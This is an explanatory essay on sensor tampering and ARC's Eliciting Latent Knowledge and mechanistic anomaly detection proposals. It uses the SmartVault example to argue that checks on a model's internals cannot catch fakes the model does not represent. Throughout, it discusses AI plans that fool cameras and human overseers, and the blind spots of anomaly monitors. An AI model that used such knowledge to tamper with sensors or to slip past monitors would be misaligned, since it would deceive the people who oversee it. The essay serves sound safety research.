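# Sensor tampering that a predictive model does not represent

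## The vault, the predictor and what it means for a model to know something

Sensor tampering is any act that makes a sensor reading look right when what the sensor is meant to measure has gone wrong. A burglar who tapes a photograph of an empty corridor over a security camera tampers with a sensor, and so does a factory manager who pipes clean air into a pollution monitor. This matters for AI safety because developers may come to choose an AI system's actions by their predicted effect on sensors. If a plan that tampers with the sensors scores as well as a plan that achieves the goal, a search for high-scoring plans can find either.

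Researchers have proposed two remedies that work from inside the AI system. One is to train the predictive model to answer questions about what it has computed, including whether the cameras will show the truth. The other is to inspect the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, for signs that it produced a reassuring prediction in an unusual way. Both depend on the tampering leaving some trace in the model's computation, and a fake that the model cannot predict may leave none.

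### The SmartVault

The usual thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and actuators. The actuators can stop even very sophisticated robbers if they are used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system does it.

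That system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes past observations and a proposed action sequence and forecasts what the sensors will show. People judge how good forecast videos look, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then considers many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast video the second model rates best.

A person can follow some simple action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and the person can judge those only by the forecast video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the lens, also produces a good video. The search selects plans whose forecast video looks good, so it can pick one of these even if the AI has no malice.

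Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would help, but they are unwilling to rely on them. This is partly because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is already in a bad position.

### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly forecast the footage from a complicated plan that includes tampering correctly without having worked out that the camera would stop showing the room. A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out about the world in order to predict, whether or not its output states it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to answer questions truthfully according to that knowledge.

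To make the argument precise, they assume a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. A variable can represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as specific as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the distribution for the second part of the video. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must appear somewhere in that joint distribution. The argument does not cover a predictor that forecasts a diamond for some other reason and happens to be right.

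The reporter is the part of the model that answers questions. It is added to the predictor, shares its computation and works from its internal state. ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. A person might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator would search the points for the diamond and report which of the human descriptions fits.

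Training may instead produce a reporter that works out what a human viewer would believe after watching the video. People can only supply reliable answers for situations they understand, and in those situations this reporter gives exactly the same answers as a direct translator. The two give different answers when a plan is good enough to fool the viewer, which is when the owner needs the truth. A solution to ELK must therefore yield a model that runs about as fast and predicts about as well as the original, and that never gives an answer A which it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer A′.

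The reporter need not explain how the tampering works, which might involve technology nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues would accept even "it just happened by chance", provided the reporter does not claim that the diamond is on screen for the ordinary reason, that it is still there.

### Checking the mechanism

Christiano turned this idea of an ordinary reason into a second approach, which needs no questions and answers. He set it out in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input when the model's output arises by a different internal mechanism from the one that produced it on trusted data. The definition has four ingredients:

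- a function f, which runs the model on an input and returns a number for some property of its output, such as whether it forecasts that the diamond will appear safe;
- a trusted data set D, on which the diamond appears safe only because it is safe;
- a normal explanation π, an account of how the model's weights and the trusted inputs together produce the regular forecast that the diamond stays on camera;
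- a new input x*, on which the model again forecasts a diamond.

MAD is then the task of deciding whether π still accounts for f(x*). More exactly, f varies over D around an average E[f], and the task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

The explanation π covers the finished model and leaves out its training history. A crude predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, in which case π is short. A predictor that simulates physics would forecast a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same for a different reason, which is that the robber noted how the diamond looked and built something to match. Christiano holds that the reason is different even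 if the replica is correct to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, whereas here someone engineered a very large disturbance to leave everything looking the same.

MAD should flag x* when the model's prediction comes from a mechanism that the trusted data never used, whether or not x* looks strange. Ordinary anomaly detection instead picks out inputs that seem to come from a different source than the rest. If the owner repaints the vault green, the footage will resemble nothing in D, but the model may still predict a diamond through the same mechanism as before, in which case MAD should pass it. Footage of an unremarkable evening can set off a mechanism that the trusted data never used, and MAD should then flag it.

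In practice π will combine many reasons, and tampering may be among them, since even a careful owner cannot be certain that D is clean. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a cautious rule, which uses a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases that could be due to bad reasons. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the effect on D is a candidate for the complete set of good ones, and a new input passes only if every candidate set explains it. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody came in 90 per cent of cases, because the vault stopped a robber in 9.99 per cent, and because of tampering in 0.01 per cent, with ε at 0.1 per cent. The first two reasons cover 99.99 per cent, so they form a candidate set without tampering, and an input fails if the diamond appears safe only because of tampering. An input on which the vault stops a robber passes,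 because every candidate set must include that reason. These reasons are mechanisms inside the model, so the rule can take tampering into account only where the model has a mechanism for it.

MAD remains a proposal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and published by June 2026, says that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models predict well. ARC has kept the broader aim. *Returning to ARC*, written by its returning executive director and published by August 2026, says that the main focus for the next six months is finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misalignment, which covers MAD but does not single it out.

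### What counts as knowing

Whether either approach can do anything about a particular fake depends on whether the model knows about it, and "know" is hard to define for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have a formal definition, but they offer seven informal criteria for recognising when a model answered A although it knew that A′ was better.

Five of these describe the situation. First, the question is clearly about something in the real world, call it Z (here, whether the camera is showing the room). Second, A and A′ are very different answers. Third, Z has observable effects that people roughly understand. Fourth, the model understands how people talk about Z, and would answer correctly in cases that people can judge if training rewarded it for doing so. Fifth, Z affects the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, in that different forecasts would have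 scored well if Z had been different.

The last two are about the computation, and they do most of the work in what follows:

- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because of that correlation.
- On the particular input in question, the model's output scores much better in the real world, where A′ is the right answer, than it would in a counterfactual world where A is the better answer, and it does so by virtue of that same feature.

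A feature may be a single number in the activations or a complicated function of thousands of them, but it must help the model predict. If a guard wears a different tie on Fridays, some activation will correlate with the day of the week, but there is little reason to say that the model knows it is Friday unless tracking the day improves its forecasts. The condition on the particular input is needed because a predictor might have a feature that tracks false pictures in general and still make tonight's forecast without using it.

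Christiano and colleagues present the seven criteria as strong evidence of knowledge when they all hold together. They do not claim that a model must satisfy them to know something, and they allow that someone might construct a case that satisfies all seven in which, intuitively, the model did not know. They leave the final decision to human judgment. They accept this vagueness because every existing proposal for ELK already fails on examples where nobody would dispute that the model knew, so borderline cases can wait. That reasoning is fair for their purpose, but it works less well for tampering that a model cannot foresee, because there the dispute is about whether the model knows.

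### Two thefts, one picture

The two conditions on the computation suggest a distinction that Christiano and colleagues don't name. In this report, tampering is represented if some feature of the model's computation both varies with whether the tampering happens and helps the model predict. Otherwise, it is unrepresented.

Suppose that on each of two evenings an outsider steals the diamond from the vault, and the camera keeps showing a diamond. An outsider is any person or system other than the AI under inspection or anyone acting on its plan.

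On the first evening, the predictor's input footage shows a man in the corridor with a crowbar and a life-size photograph of the pedestal, and the proposed actions leave the door unlocked. The predictor infers that he will take the diamond, which alone would lead it to forecast an empty pedestal. But it also infers that he will hang the photograph in front of the lens, so it forecasts a diamond. If the feature that tracks the photograph were removed, the forecast would be wrong. If the man had taken the diamond but forgotten the photograph, the forecast of a diamond would have scored badly. Both conditions hold, so the predictor represents the tampering. A direct translator therefore has something to translate, and the predictor does not reach its forecast in the way that π describes.

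(The choice of comparison matters here. Against an evening with no thief at all, the footage would look much the same and the forecast would score about equally well in both worlds. Christiano and colleagues speak only of "some kind of counterfactual", which leaves the choice open.)

On the second evening, the thief has found a flaw in the camera's software that no engineer knows about and no training example involved. From a van outside, he feeds an hour of old footage into the system while a partner takes the diamond from its pedestal. The predictor's input contains no information about the flaw, the van or the partner. The predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, as it does on every quiet evening, because a diamond that nobody disturbs stays where it is. The old footage shows one, so the forecast is correct by coincidence. Every number in the computation would have been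 the same if the thief had stayed at home. The question "is the camera showing the room?" is as clear as it was on the first evening and has the same answer, but this tampering is unrepresented because no feature of the computation varies with that answer.

Christiano and colleagues focus almost entirely on fakes of the first sort. They come closest to the second in an appendix on adversaries who try to manipulate people's values over the long run. There they concede that an AI "completely oblivious" to the possibility of an adversary cannot defend anyone. They guess that an AI is more likely to be able to reason abstractly about an adversary's presence but unable to work out any particular move the adversary might make.

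The man in the van is tampering with the sensors in one particular way. If the owner can inspect every weight and activation of the predictor, and has a question with a definite answer, what can a check on the model tell the owner about the man?

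## Why a check on the model's internals misses a cause the model does not compute

The owner can learn nothing about the man in the van by checking the model. The proof takes a few lines of probability and applies however good the check is, so a better detector or a more readable network would not change the result. It assumes that the man has left no trace in the predictor's input, but a real burglar might leave one.

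### What a detector has to work with

Detectors for MAD differ in how they compare a new input with the trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which measure how much two examples depend on the same model parameters. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* score the model's internal features and flag inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the hope behind both approaches, which is that tampering makes a detectable difference to the AI's internal reasoning.

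For the man in the van, this hope fails in four steps:

1. After training, the weights stay constant. Given an input x, which consists of past footage and a proposed action sequence, the network's arithmetic produces one set of activations, A(x).
2. The detector turns A(x) into a score s and raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold c. It may also use the weights, the trusted set or random numbers, but none of these changes when a thief turns up.
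3. Let T = 1 on nights with tampering and T = 0 on all others. Suppose that T is independent of x, meaning that the thief's nights have the same mix of footage and proposed actions as the rest.
4. Then A(x) has the same distribution on both kinds of night, and so does s. Therefore P(s > c | T = 1) = P(s > c | T = 0).

The left-hand side of that equation is the detection rate, the share of tampered nights on which the alarm goes off. The right-hand side is the false alarm rate. The two rates are equal at every threshold, so the owner can catch more of the thief's visits only by accepting more false alarms.

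The same equality holds for any s that is a function of A(x), whether s is an influence score, a test of whether the normal explanation π still applies, or the opinion of a person who has read every activation. It also holds for a reporter's answer, which is a function of A(x) too. Even if the owner learned the date of every past visit and trained a detector on those labels, the detector would find no pattern that held up on new nights, because the inputs contain none.

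### Ten thousand nights

Suppose the predictor watches the vault for 10,000 nights, and on 20 of them an outsider tampers with the camera in a way that is independent of x. The owner sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate is 1 per cent. On average, the nights then divide as follows:

| | Tampered nights | Other nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| No alarm | 19.8 | 9,880.2 | 9,900 |
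| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 100 alarms, of which 0.2 on average fall on tampered nights. An alarm therefore has a 0.2 per cent chance of marking a real case, the same as a night chosen at random. A night without an alarm carries the same risk, so passing the check is no reassurance. If the owner lowers the threshold until half of all nights set off the alarm, the detector will flag 10 of the 20 visits, but the chance that an alarm marks a real case will still be 0.2 per cent.

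Luck can make such a detector look better than it is. If alarms occur independently from night to night, there is about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that at least one occurs on a tampered night. An owner who later learned of a burglary that night might conclude that the detector works.

Suppose instead that the predictor did represent the tampering, and the detector caught 90 per cent of cases at the same false alarm rate. It would then raise about 118 alarms, 18 of them real. The chance of tampering after an alarm would be 15 per cent, which is easily enough to justify going to check the vault.

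### When the thief leaves a trace in the input

Exact independence is a strong assumption. A burglar may prefer dark nights, bank holidays or the shift of a sleepy guard, and the footage may show any of these. There is a bound that covers such cases. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Then

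detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV of A(x) ≤ TV of x,

where each TV compares tampered nights with untampered ones. The first inequality holds because "the alarm goes off" is one event that A(x) determines, so its probability cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any event. The second holds because every event about A(x) is also an event about x, namely that x is one of the inputs that lead to such activations. The network can discard information about the night, but it has no way to add any. (It can also carry information that its forecast never uses, so the activations may hold a faint trace of tampering that the model does not represent.)

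The bound limits every possible detector. If TV of x is 0.05 and the owner tolerates 1 per cent false alarms, no detector can catch more than 6 per cent of visits, or 1.2 of the 20. A larger network with the same inputs has the same limit.

Even when the bound is high, the detector may be responding to something other than the fake. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of the thief's nights and on 30 per cent of the others, and that x differs in no other way. The TV of x is then 0.3, and an alarm that goes off whenever it rains reaches the bound. Over the 10,000 nights, it goes off on 12 of the 20 visits and on 2,994 nights without a visit, so the chance of tampering given an alarm is 0.4 per cent. That is double the base rate, but a weather report would give the owner the same information.

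The bound therefore depends on what the predictor receives as its input x. If x included street-camera footage of the van, T would no longer be independent of x, and a good enough model might infer the van's purpose. When the AI's own proposed actions do the tampering, those actions are part of x, so the bound allows a very high detection rate.

### Before the night and after it

The owner can run a check when the predictor makes its forecast, before anyone carries out the plan, or the next morning, when the model interprets the actual feed.

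MAD is meant to be applied when the AI makes its forecast. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, explained in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan that he wants to check the AI's prediction about whether the diamond will still be there, not the sensor readings that arrive after the AI has acted. The mechanisms to be checked are those "from the AI's perspective". He distrusts the later readings because an AI might hack every camera and heartbeat monitor so thoroughly that a lone survivor, shut in a box with access to every sensor ever made, could not tell whether anyone else was alive. A check on the prediction could still reveal that plan, because the AI had to work it out. But nothing the AI worked out includes the man in the van, so the equality from step 4 fully applies to him at the time of the forecast.

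It is natural to hope that the morning check does better, since the model now has the fake itself in front of it. Call the night's feed y. The activations become A(x, y), and Bayes' rule gives the odds that the feed is a fake:

odds after seeing y = odds before × P(y | x, T = 1) / P(y | x, T = 0).

If the fake is just like an ordinary feed, y is equally likely with and without tampering, so the fraction equals 1. The odds stay at 20 to 9,980, and the detection rate again equals the false alarm rate.

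It is hard to make a fake feed "just like an ordinary feed", and the man in the van may not manage it. He replays an old hour, but a real camera never produces the same image noise twice, so an exact repeat would be overwhelming evidence of a fake if the model has the original hour among its inputs. To avoid this, he needs footage that looks like a new hour. Smaller flaws can also help the owner. If half of his feeds contain a certain flicker and 1 per cent of honest feeds do, the owner will see the flicker on about 10 tampered nights and 100 others, which raises the chance of tampering from 0.2 to about 9 per cent. The morning check is therefore worth running, but only because the forgery may contain mistakes.

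*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly. In a measurement anomaly, an outside draw replaces only the observed readout. In a mechanistic anomaly, an outside draw replaces the process that produces the true value, so the change can spread to whatever that value affects. The van burglary combines the two, since the partner moves the diamond and the replayed footage replaces the readout that would have shown the move. In the paper, the false readout is an outlier and so can be detected statistically, whereas a competent thief uses a false readout from the ordinary range.

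The word "mechanistic" there refers to processes in the world, whereas in MAD it refers to processes inside the model. One of the best-known examples in the MAD literature shifts from one meaning to the other.

### The swap between two frames

π is an account of the model's computation, so it fails only if something in that computation departs from it. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano concludes that π does not apply when a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. That is true of the atoms in the vault, but it does not show that the model's computation departed from π.

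If a predictor simulates physics and its input shows the robber at the door with a replica under his coat, then in the simulation the original atoms leave the pedestal after frame 100 and new ones are in place by frame 101. One step of π is that the atoms in frame 101 are where they were in frame 100 because no small disturbance could dislodge them. That step is false here, so π no longer explains why the forecast shows a diamond, and MAD should flag the input.

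If the robber is in the world but not in the model's input, the diamond's simulated atoms still sit undisturbed from frame 100 to frame 101, simulated light reflects off them, and the model forecasts a diamond. Every step of π holds, so the detector's output of "normal" is correct about the model. An owner who takes this to mean that the diamond is still on its pedestal is mistaken.

Christiano suggests that it may be fundamentally impossible for a robber to steal the diamond while the camera still shows it undisturbed "for the normal reason". This seems right as a claim about causes in the vault, but it applies to the model's forecast only if the model computes what the robber does.

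Ramana Kumar raised a related objection in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post. He distinguished two explanations of why the model forecasts a diamond on the trusted data. The first, ɸ, is that there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor predicts well. The second, π, traces how the predictor's circuits produce the forecast and has little to do with real diamonds. On a new input, π might still hold when ɸ does not. Kumar was thinking of models with strange concepts. What looks like object permanence might be a group of circuits that happens to behave that way on the training data, or the model's notion of a diamond might be one that no human would accept.

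Christiano replied that he was happy to assume the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange, but he did not think the situation was possible. He asked for a concrete example. He wanted to know what was happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, whether people could describe it, and what circuit, with what explanation, would cover both ordinary object permanence and the new trick.

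The man in the van is an example of a cause the model does not compute, even though the model's concepts can be as ordinary as the owner's. He is replaying old footage, which people can easily describe. The model needs no circuit for the replay, because its forecast for a quiet evening already matches what he puts on the screen. Christiano proposes testing every part of π that accounts for all but a small share ε of the trusted behaviour. That does not help either, because the model processes the man's evenings like any other quiet evenings, so the test will flag them exactly as often.

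This is probably not the example Christiano wanted. He was looking for a model that outwits its overseers, but here neither the model nor its overseers detect the tampering. He also said he was much less worried about predictive models that are simply wrong, since developers can correct them by training on the new data. But this model predicts the camera correctly despite being wrong about the room, so if the training loss measures only the camera, there is no error for training to correct.

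### Two sensors and one common cause

Christiano designed a more refined proposal for another problem, which is that MAD may flag a clever defence that stops a thief as well as flagging tampering. This can happen if the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, because the defence is then as new to the detector as tampering is. Xu told Filan that the owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, whatever the reason, but wants it to appear on camera for the normal reason.

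The proposal is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. They meet at "the diamond is safe" if nobody steals the diamond or a defence works, but not if a robber fakes each reading separately.

In Xu's numerical example, a diamond is present half the time during training and two sensors each detect it, so each sensor reads "yes" 50 per cent of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would read "yes" together 25 per cent of the time, but they do so 50 per cent of the time. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals the variance of the diamond's presence, so the diamond accounts for all of it. If each sensor also gives a false "yes" one time in a thousand, independently of the other, both will do so one time in a million. An explanation can leave out these double misfires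 and still cover more than 99.9 per cent of what happened in training.

On a new input, the method searches for explanations that cover nearly all of the joint "yes" readings in training and also account for each sensor's reading on the new input separately. From these, it picks the one that does least to explain why both sensors read "yes" at once. If a defence has protected the diamond, even this explanation has to include the diamond's safety, which accounts for the joint reading. If someone has faked each sensor's reading, the explanation can include the two fakes but leave out their combination, as it could with the double misfires. The joint reading is then unexplained, and the method flags the input.

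In Xu's example, a predictor takes the positions of five levers as input, and pulling each lever costs one dollar. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber. Lever four switches on one sensor, and lever five switches on the other. A search for the cheapest plan that turns both sensors on will pick levers four and five, for two dollars. The method should reject that plan in favour of the wall, and it can because the levers are part of the input and the predictor computes what each one does.

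Suppose instead that all five levers are off, the predictor predicts no robber, and an outsider in a cellar next door has wired both sensors to read "yes". The outsider is now the actual common cause of the two readings, but the model has no variable for him. In the model, both readings still trace back to the diamond, as they did throughout training, and every explanation that covers the training data also explains this joint reading. The method passes the input because it correctly identifies the diamond as the only common cause the model contains.

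A hundred sensors would be harder to tamper with, but the result inside the model would be the same as long as the outsider faked them all. If he forgot to fake the pressure plate, it would read "empty" and the forecast would turn out wrong, which the owner could see without looking inside the model.

The proposal has difficulties even when the model does represent the tampering. Filan pointed out that if a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, that wish explains both readings and so is a common cause. Xu answered that a mechanism has to be more detailed than a wish and include how the AI manipulated each sensor, but he called the area confusing. In 2022, Christiano had mostly put the idea aside until a clearer notion of explanation was available. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that he still expects explanations to help developers define goals by the causes of what they observe.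 ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the real bottleneck.

### Is it true by definition?

A defender of MAD could reply that nobody promised it would find fakes that the model knows nothing about. Christiano comes close to saying this in the comments. He says the approach depends on a fuzzy philosophical claim about heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do by plausible steps that fall short of proof. He claims that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on the training set also applies to the current input, then the model does not know that anything weird is happening. Equivalently, if the model does know, at least one of these arguments will not apply to the input, and the detector can look for that failure.

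Kumar objected that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would be an input on which the predictor correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is unsafe, and the usual explanation still applies. But Kumar argued that if the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe, the usual explanation does not apply, so no counterexample can exist. In his view, ARC had simply defined "the predictor knows P" as "some explanation of its outputs starts from P", and then declared the problem solved because one can compare explanations.

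Christiano denied that this was a matter of definition, on three grounds:

- People can judge intuitively whether a model knows the difference between two mechanisms. They can therefore look for a model that knows the difference although no heuristic argument separates the two.
- They can drop the word "know" and look for a trained model that follows a complex, coherent plan to tamper with sensors while no heuristic argument tells this apart from normal operation. He says this is what he ultimately cares about.
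- If researchers learn to find heuristic arguments, they can test the method on real cases of tampering and on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model.

He added that the approach could also fail at many earlier steps, such as finding a workable notion of explanation. He thought Kumar's complaint was that it is hard to judge step three of a plan before anyone has finished step one.

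The claim could be wrong, and Christiano's side of this exchange seems stronger. The ELK report's criteria for knowledge are that a feature of the computation tracks the fact and lowers the loss. These criteria do not involve heuristic arguments, so a model could in principle meet them all while every small explanation from training still applied.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a possible example from number theory, the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n, raises it to the nth power, divides by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, whatever the choice of a. Non-primes that always pass are called Carmichael numbers. They are rare, but a search for numbers that pass the test and also have some unusual property could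 turn up many of them, much as a search for plans with good forecast videos can turn up tampering. If no efficient method could tell primes from Carmichael numbers, a number could pass by either of two distinct mechanisms, with no practical way to tell which. Such methods do exist, so the example does not refute the claim that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable. Even so, the Alignment Research Center puts only about a 20 per cent chance on there being a true, formal version of that claim that is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

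Even if that version turned out to be true, it would not expose the man in the van. The predictor's input on the night of the burglary does not contain enough information to determine whether there is a van outside, so no amount of computation can find the answer. This differs from checking whether 561 is prime, which anyone with enough time can do by factoring the number.

Christiano's claim still holds here, since the model does not know about the tampering. But to conclude that the diamond is safe because the check found nothing, the owner must also assume that the model would know if someone were tampering. The same ARC post treats a version of this premise as a separate task. One of its fallback plans is to define knowledge formally, build algorithms that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and then verify that the AI understands the situation well enough to know whether it is tampering.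 The post also warns against excusing a failure by saying the AI "didn't know" while that word is vague enough to excuse any failure.

Anyone extending that verification to outsiders would have to test whether the predictor represents every way of faking the camera. The man in the van uses a flaw that no engineer has found, so the engineers could not have included it in the test.

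## How a model can predict a faked feed correctly without knowing it is faked

An owner who cannot list every way of faking the camera might rely on the predictor's record instead. If it consistently forecasts the footage correctly, even on nights with tampering, it would seem to understand what the camera is doing. ELK relies on a similar inference from accurate prediction to knowledge. The inference is sound for many fakes but fails for the man in the van.

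### What a correct forecast proves

Christiano and colleagues apply their inference to a person who operates the vault and tries to fool coworkers watching on video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that if the predictor correctly forecast that everything would look fine, it must have identified the vulnerability the operator used, though they add that they are skipping some important subtleties.

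The argument is strongest when the fake has some feature that an honest picture would lack. Suppose a clock hangs on the wall behind the pedestal, and the thief's photograph shows it at 9.14. A predictor that did not represent the photograph would forecast moving hands and be wrong within a minute. If it instead forecasts that the hands will stay at 9.14, it must have inferred which photograph will be in front of the lens.

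How much a correct forecast proves depends on how likely it would have been without the knowledge:

odds that the model knows, after a correct forecast = odds before × P(correct | knows) / P(correct | does not know).

A twelve-hour dial has 720 minutes, so even a model that predicted a stopped clock without representing the photograph, and picked the minute at random, would be right only once in 720 tries on average. If a model that represents the photograph is always right, one correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of that model over the random one by 720.

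Christiano and colleagues give a general reason to expect large factors like this. They list several ways a picture of healthy people can misrepresent the facts: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may point at a moving picture, or the people on screen may be actors. Any of these breaks the normal causal link between scene and picture. The picture could then look like almost anything, and it will look normal only if somebody works hard to make it so.

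### Two omissions that cancel

That last step also explains the exception. The forger makes the picture look normal, so the model doesn't have to work out how to do it. The man in the van replays footage that matches the model's default prediction, the forecast it makes assuming no interference. A model that doesn't represent him at all is as likely to be right as one that represents him fully, so the factor in the formula is 1 and the correct forecast is no evidence of whether the model represents the tampering.

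It helps to separate the theft from the fake, because a predictor can miss either. On a night when both happen and the fake is good, there are four possibilities:

| What the predictor foresees | What it forecasts | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and fake | Diamond | Diamond |
| Theft only | Empty pedestal | Diamond |
| Fake only | Diamond | Diamond |
| Neither | Diamond | Diamond |

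The forecast is wrong only if the predictor models the theft but not the faking of the feed. The footnote's inference, that a correct forecast shows the predictor modeled the exploit, therefore works if the predictor can model the part of the operator's plan that removes the diamond. Such a predictor would forecast an empty pedestal unless it also modeled the exploit. With the man in the van, the predictor models neither the theft nor the fake, so it correctly forecasts a feed that shows the diamond in place.

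During training, a predictor can score worse if it learns about thefts before fakes. Suppose one gang always fakes the feed when it steals. A predictor that had learned to spot the gang's thefts but not the fakes would forecast an empty pedestal each time, and be wrong because the faked feed doesn't show one. On those nights, it would score worse than a predictor that ignored the gang altogether. Training can still reach a model that understands both the thefts and the fakes.

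Christiano and colleagues note that the human operator may sometimes think of something that fools even the AI, in which case a direct translator would also answer wrongly. They also say that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event occurred. But when a fake matches the default prediction, the camera shows no such consequences to predict.

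They describe a similar coincidence when discussing how an AI should talk to people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, these people will infer miasma. But if a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the pattern would match what miasma predicts only "by coincidence", and an AI that knew this should not call it miasma. The predictor in the vault is like the people who infer miasma. It has an ordinary explanation that fits everything it observes, because somebody has arranged for it to fit.

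### Two models of one vault

A small calculation shows how little pressure there may be on a predictor to learn about fakes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Both models assign a 1 per cent chance to a theft on an ordinary night. Model A also has a variable for tampering, in which a thief fakes the feed in 10 per cent of thefts. Model B has no such variable. In B, the camera shows a diamond if and only if there was no theft.

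Model A gives a 99 per cent probability to an honest picture of the diamond and 0.1 per cent (1 per cent × 10 per cent) to a theft with a faked feed, so it forecasts a diamond on camera with probability 99.1 per cent. Model B forecasts one with probability 99.0 per cent, so an owner who compared the forecasts could easily think the two models were the same.

The two models differ more once the footage shows the diamond. Model A then gives a probability of 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1 per cent, that the real diamond is gone, while Model B gives zero. No further footage of a diamond, however odd, would raise B's estimate, because B includes no way for a diamond to appear in the footage when the real one is missing.

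Now suppose that A describes the vault correctly, and that training scores each forecast by its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what the camera then showed. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. What training gains on average by replacing B with A is

0.991 × ln(0.991/0.990) + 0.009 × ln(0.009/0.010) ≈ 0.00005 nats a night.

The two terms nearly cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs. When the diamond appears, A beats B by about 0.001 nats. When the pedestal is empty, A does worse than B by about 0.105 nats, because it gave that outcome a slightly lower probability. On nights when the feed is faked, B is completely wrong about the room, but it still trails A by only about 0.001 nats, as on any other night when a diamond appears.

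On some nights a warning sign, such as a cut fence, raises the chance of theft to 50 per cent in both models. Model A then assigns a probability of 50 per cent to an honest diamond and 5 per cent to a faked one.

| | Ordinary night | Night with a cut fence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 1% | 50% |
| A forecasts a diamond on camera | 99.1% | 55% |
| B forecasts a diamond on camera | 99.0% | 50% |
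| A's chance that it is gone, once it appears | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| B's chance that it is gone, once it appears | 0 | 0 |
| Average gain from replacing B with A | 0.00005 nats | 0.005 nats |

The gain on a night with a cut fence is about 96 times larger than on an ordinary night. A statistician using the footage to tell the models apart would need on average about 57,000 ordinary nights, or 157 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A, but only about 600 nights with a cut fence.

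In both columns, the gain is approximately f²t/(2(1 − t)), where t is the chance of theft and f is the share of thefts with a faked feed. The gain grows with t because the model gives a faked feed a low probability only when it predicts that a theft is likely. It also grows with the square of f, so rare tricks are especially hard to learn. If thieves faked the feed in 1 per cent of thefts, the gain on an ordinary night would fall about a hundredfold, to 0.0000005 nats.

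In practice, training does not choose between two finished models, and the same feature may help with many tasks. A predictor that has learned about doctored video elsewhere might apply that knowledge to the vault, even if the vault data alone would never have taught it. But the gain from a variable for fakes is small, and the same parameters could be used for other improvements. On ordinary nights, it is hard to see why training would favor that variable.

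Model A represents the fact that fakes happen, which model B does not, but nothing in its computation singles out the night of the fake. On ordinary nights it gives the same 0.1 per cent whether or not the man in the van is outside.

### When the sensor alone cannot teach the difference

The calculation so far favours learning about fakes because it holds B's theft rate at 1 per cent, and something has to keep the rate there. Suppose B learns the rate from the camera alone. Over 100,000 ordinary nights there are about 1,000 thefts, and thieves fake the feed in about 100 of them, so the camera shows an empty pedestal about 900 times. B therefore learns a theft rate of 0.9 per cent. It forecasts a diamond with probability 99.1 per cent, exactly as A does, so the gain from learning about fakes is zero.

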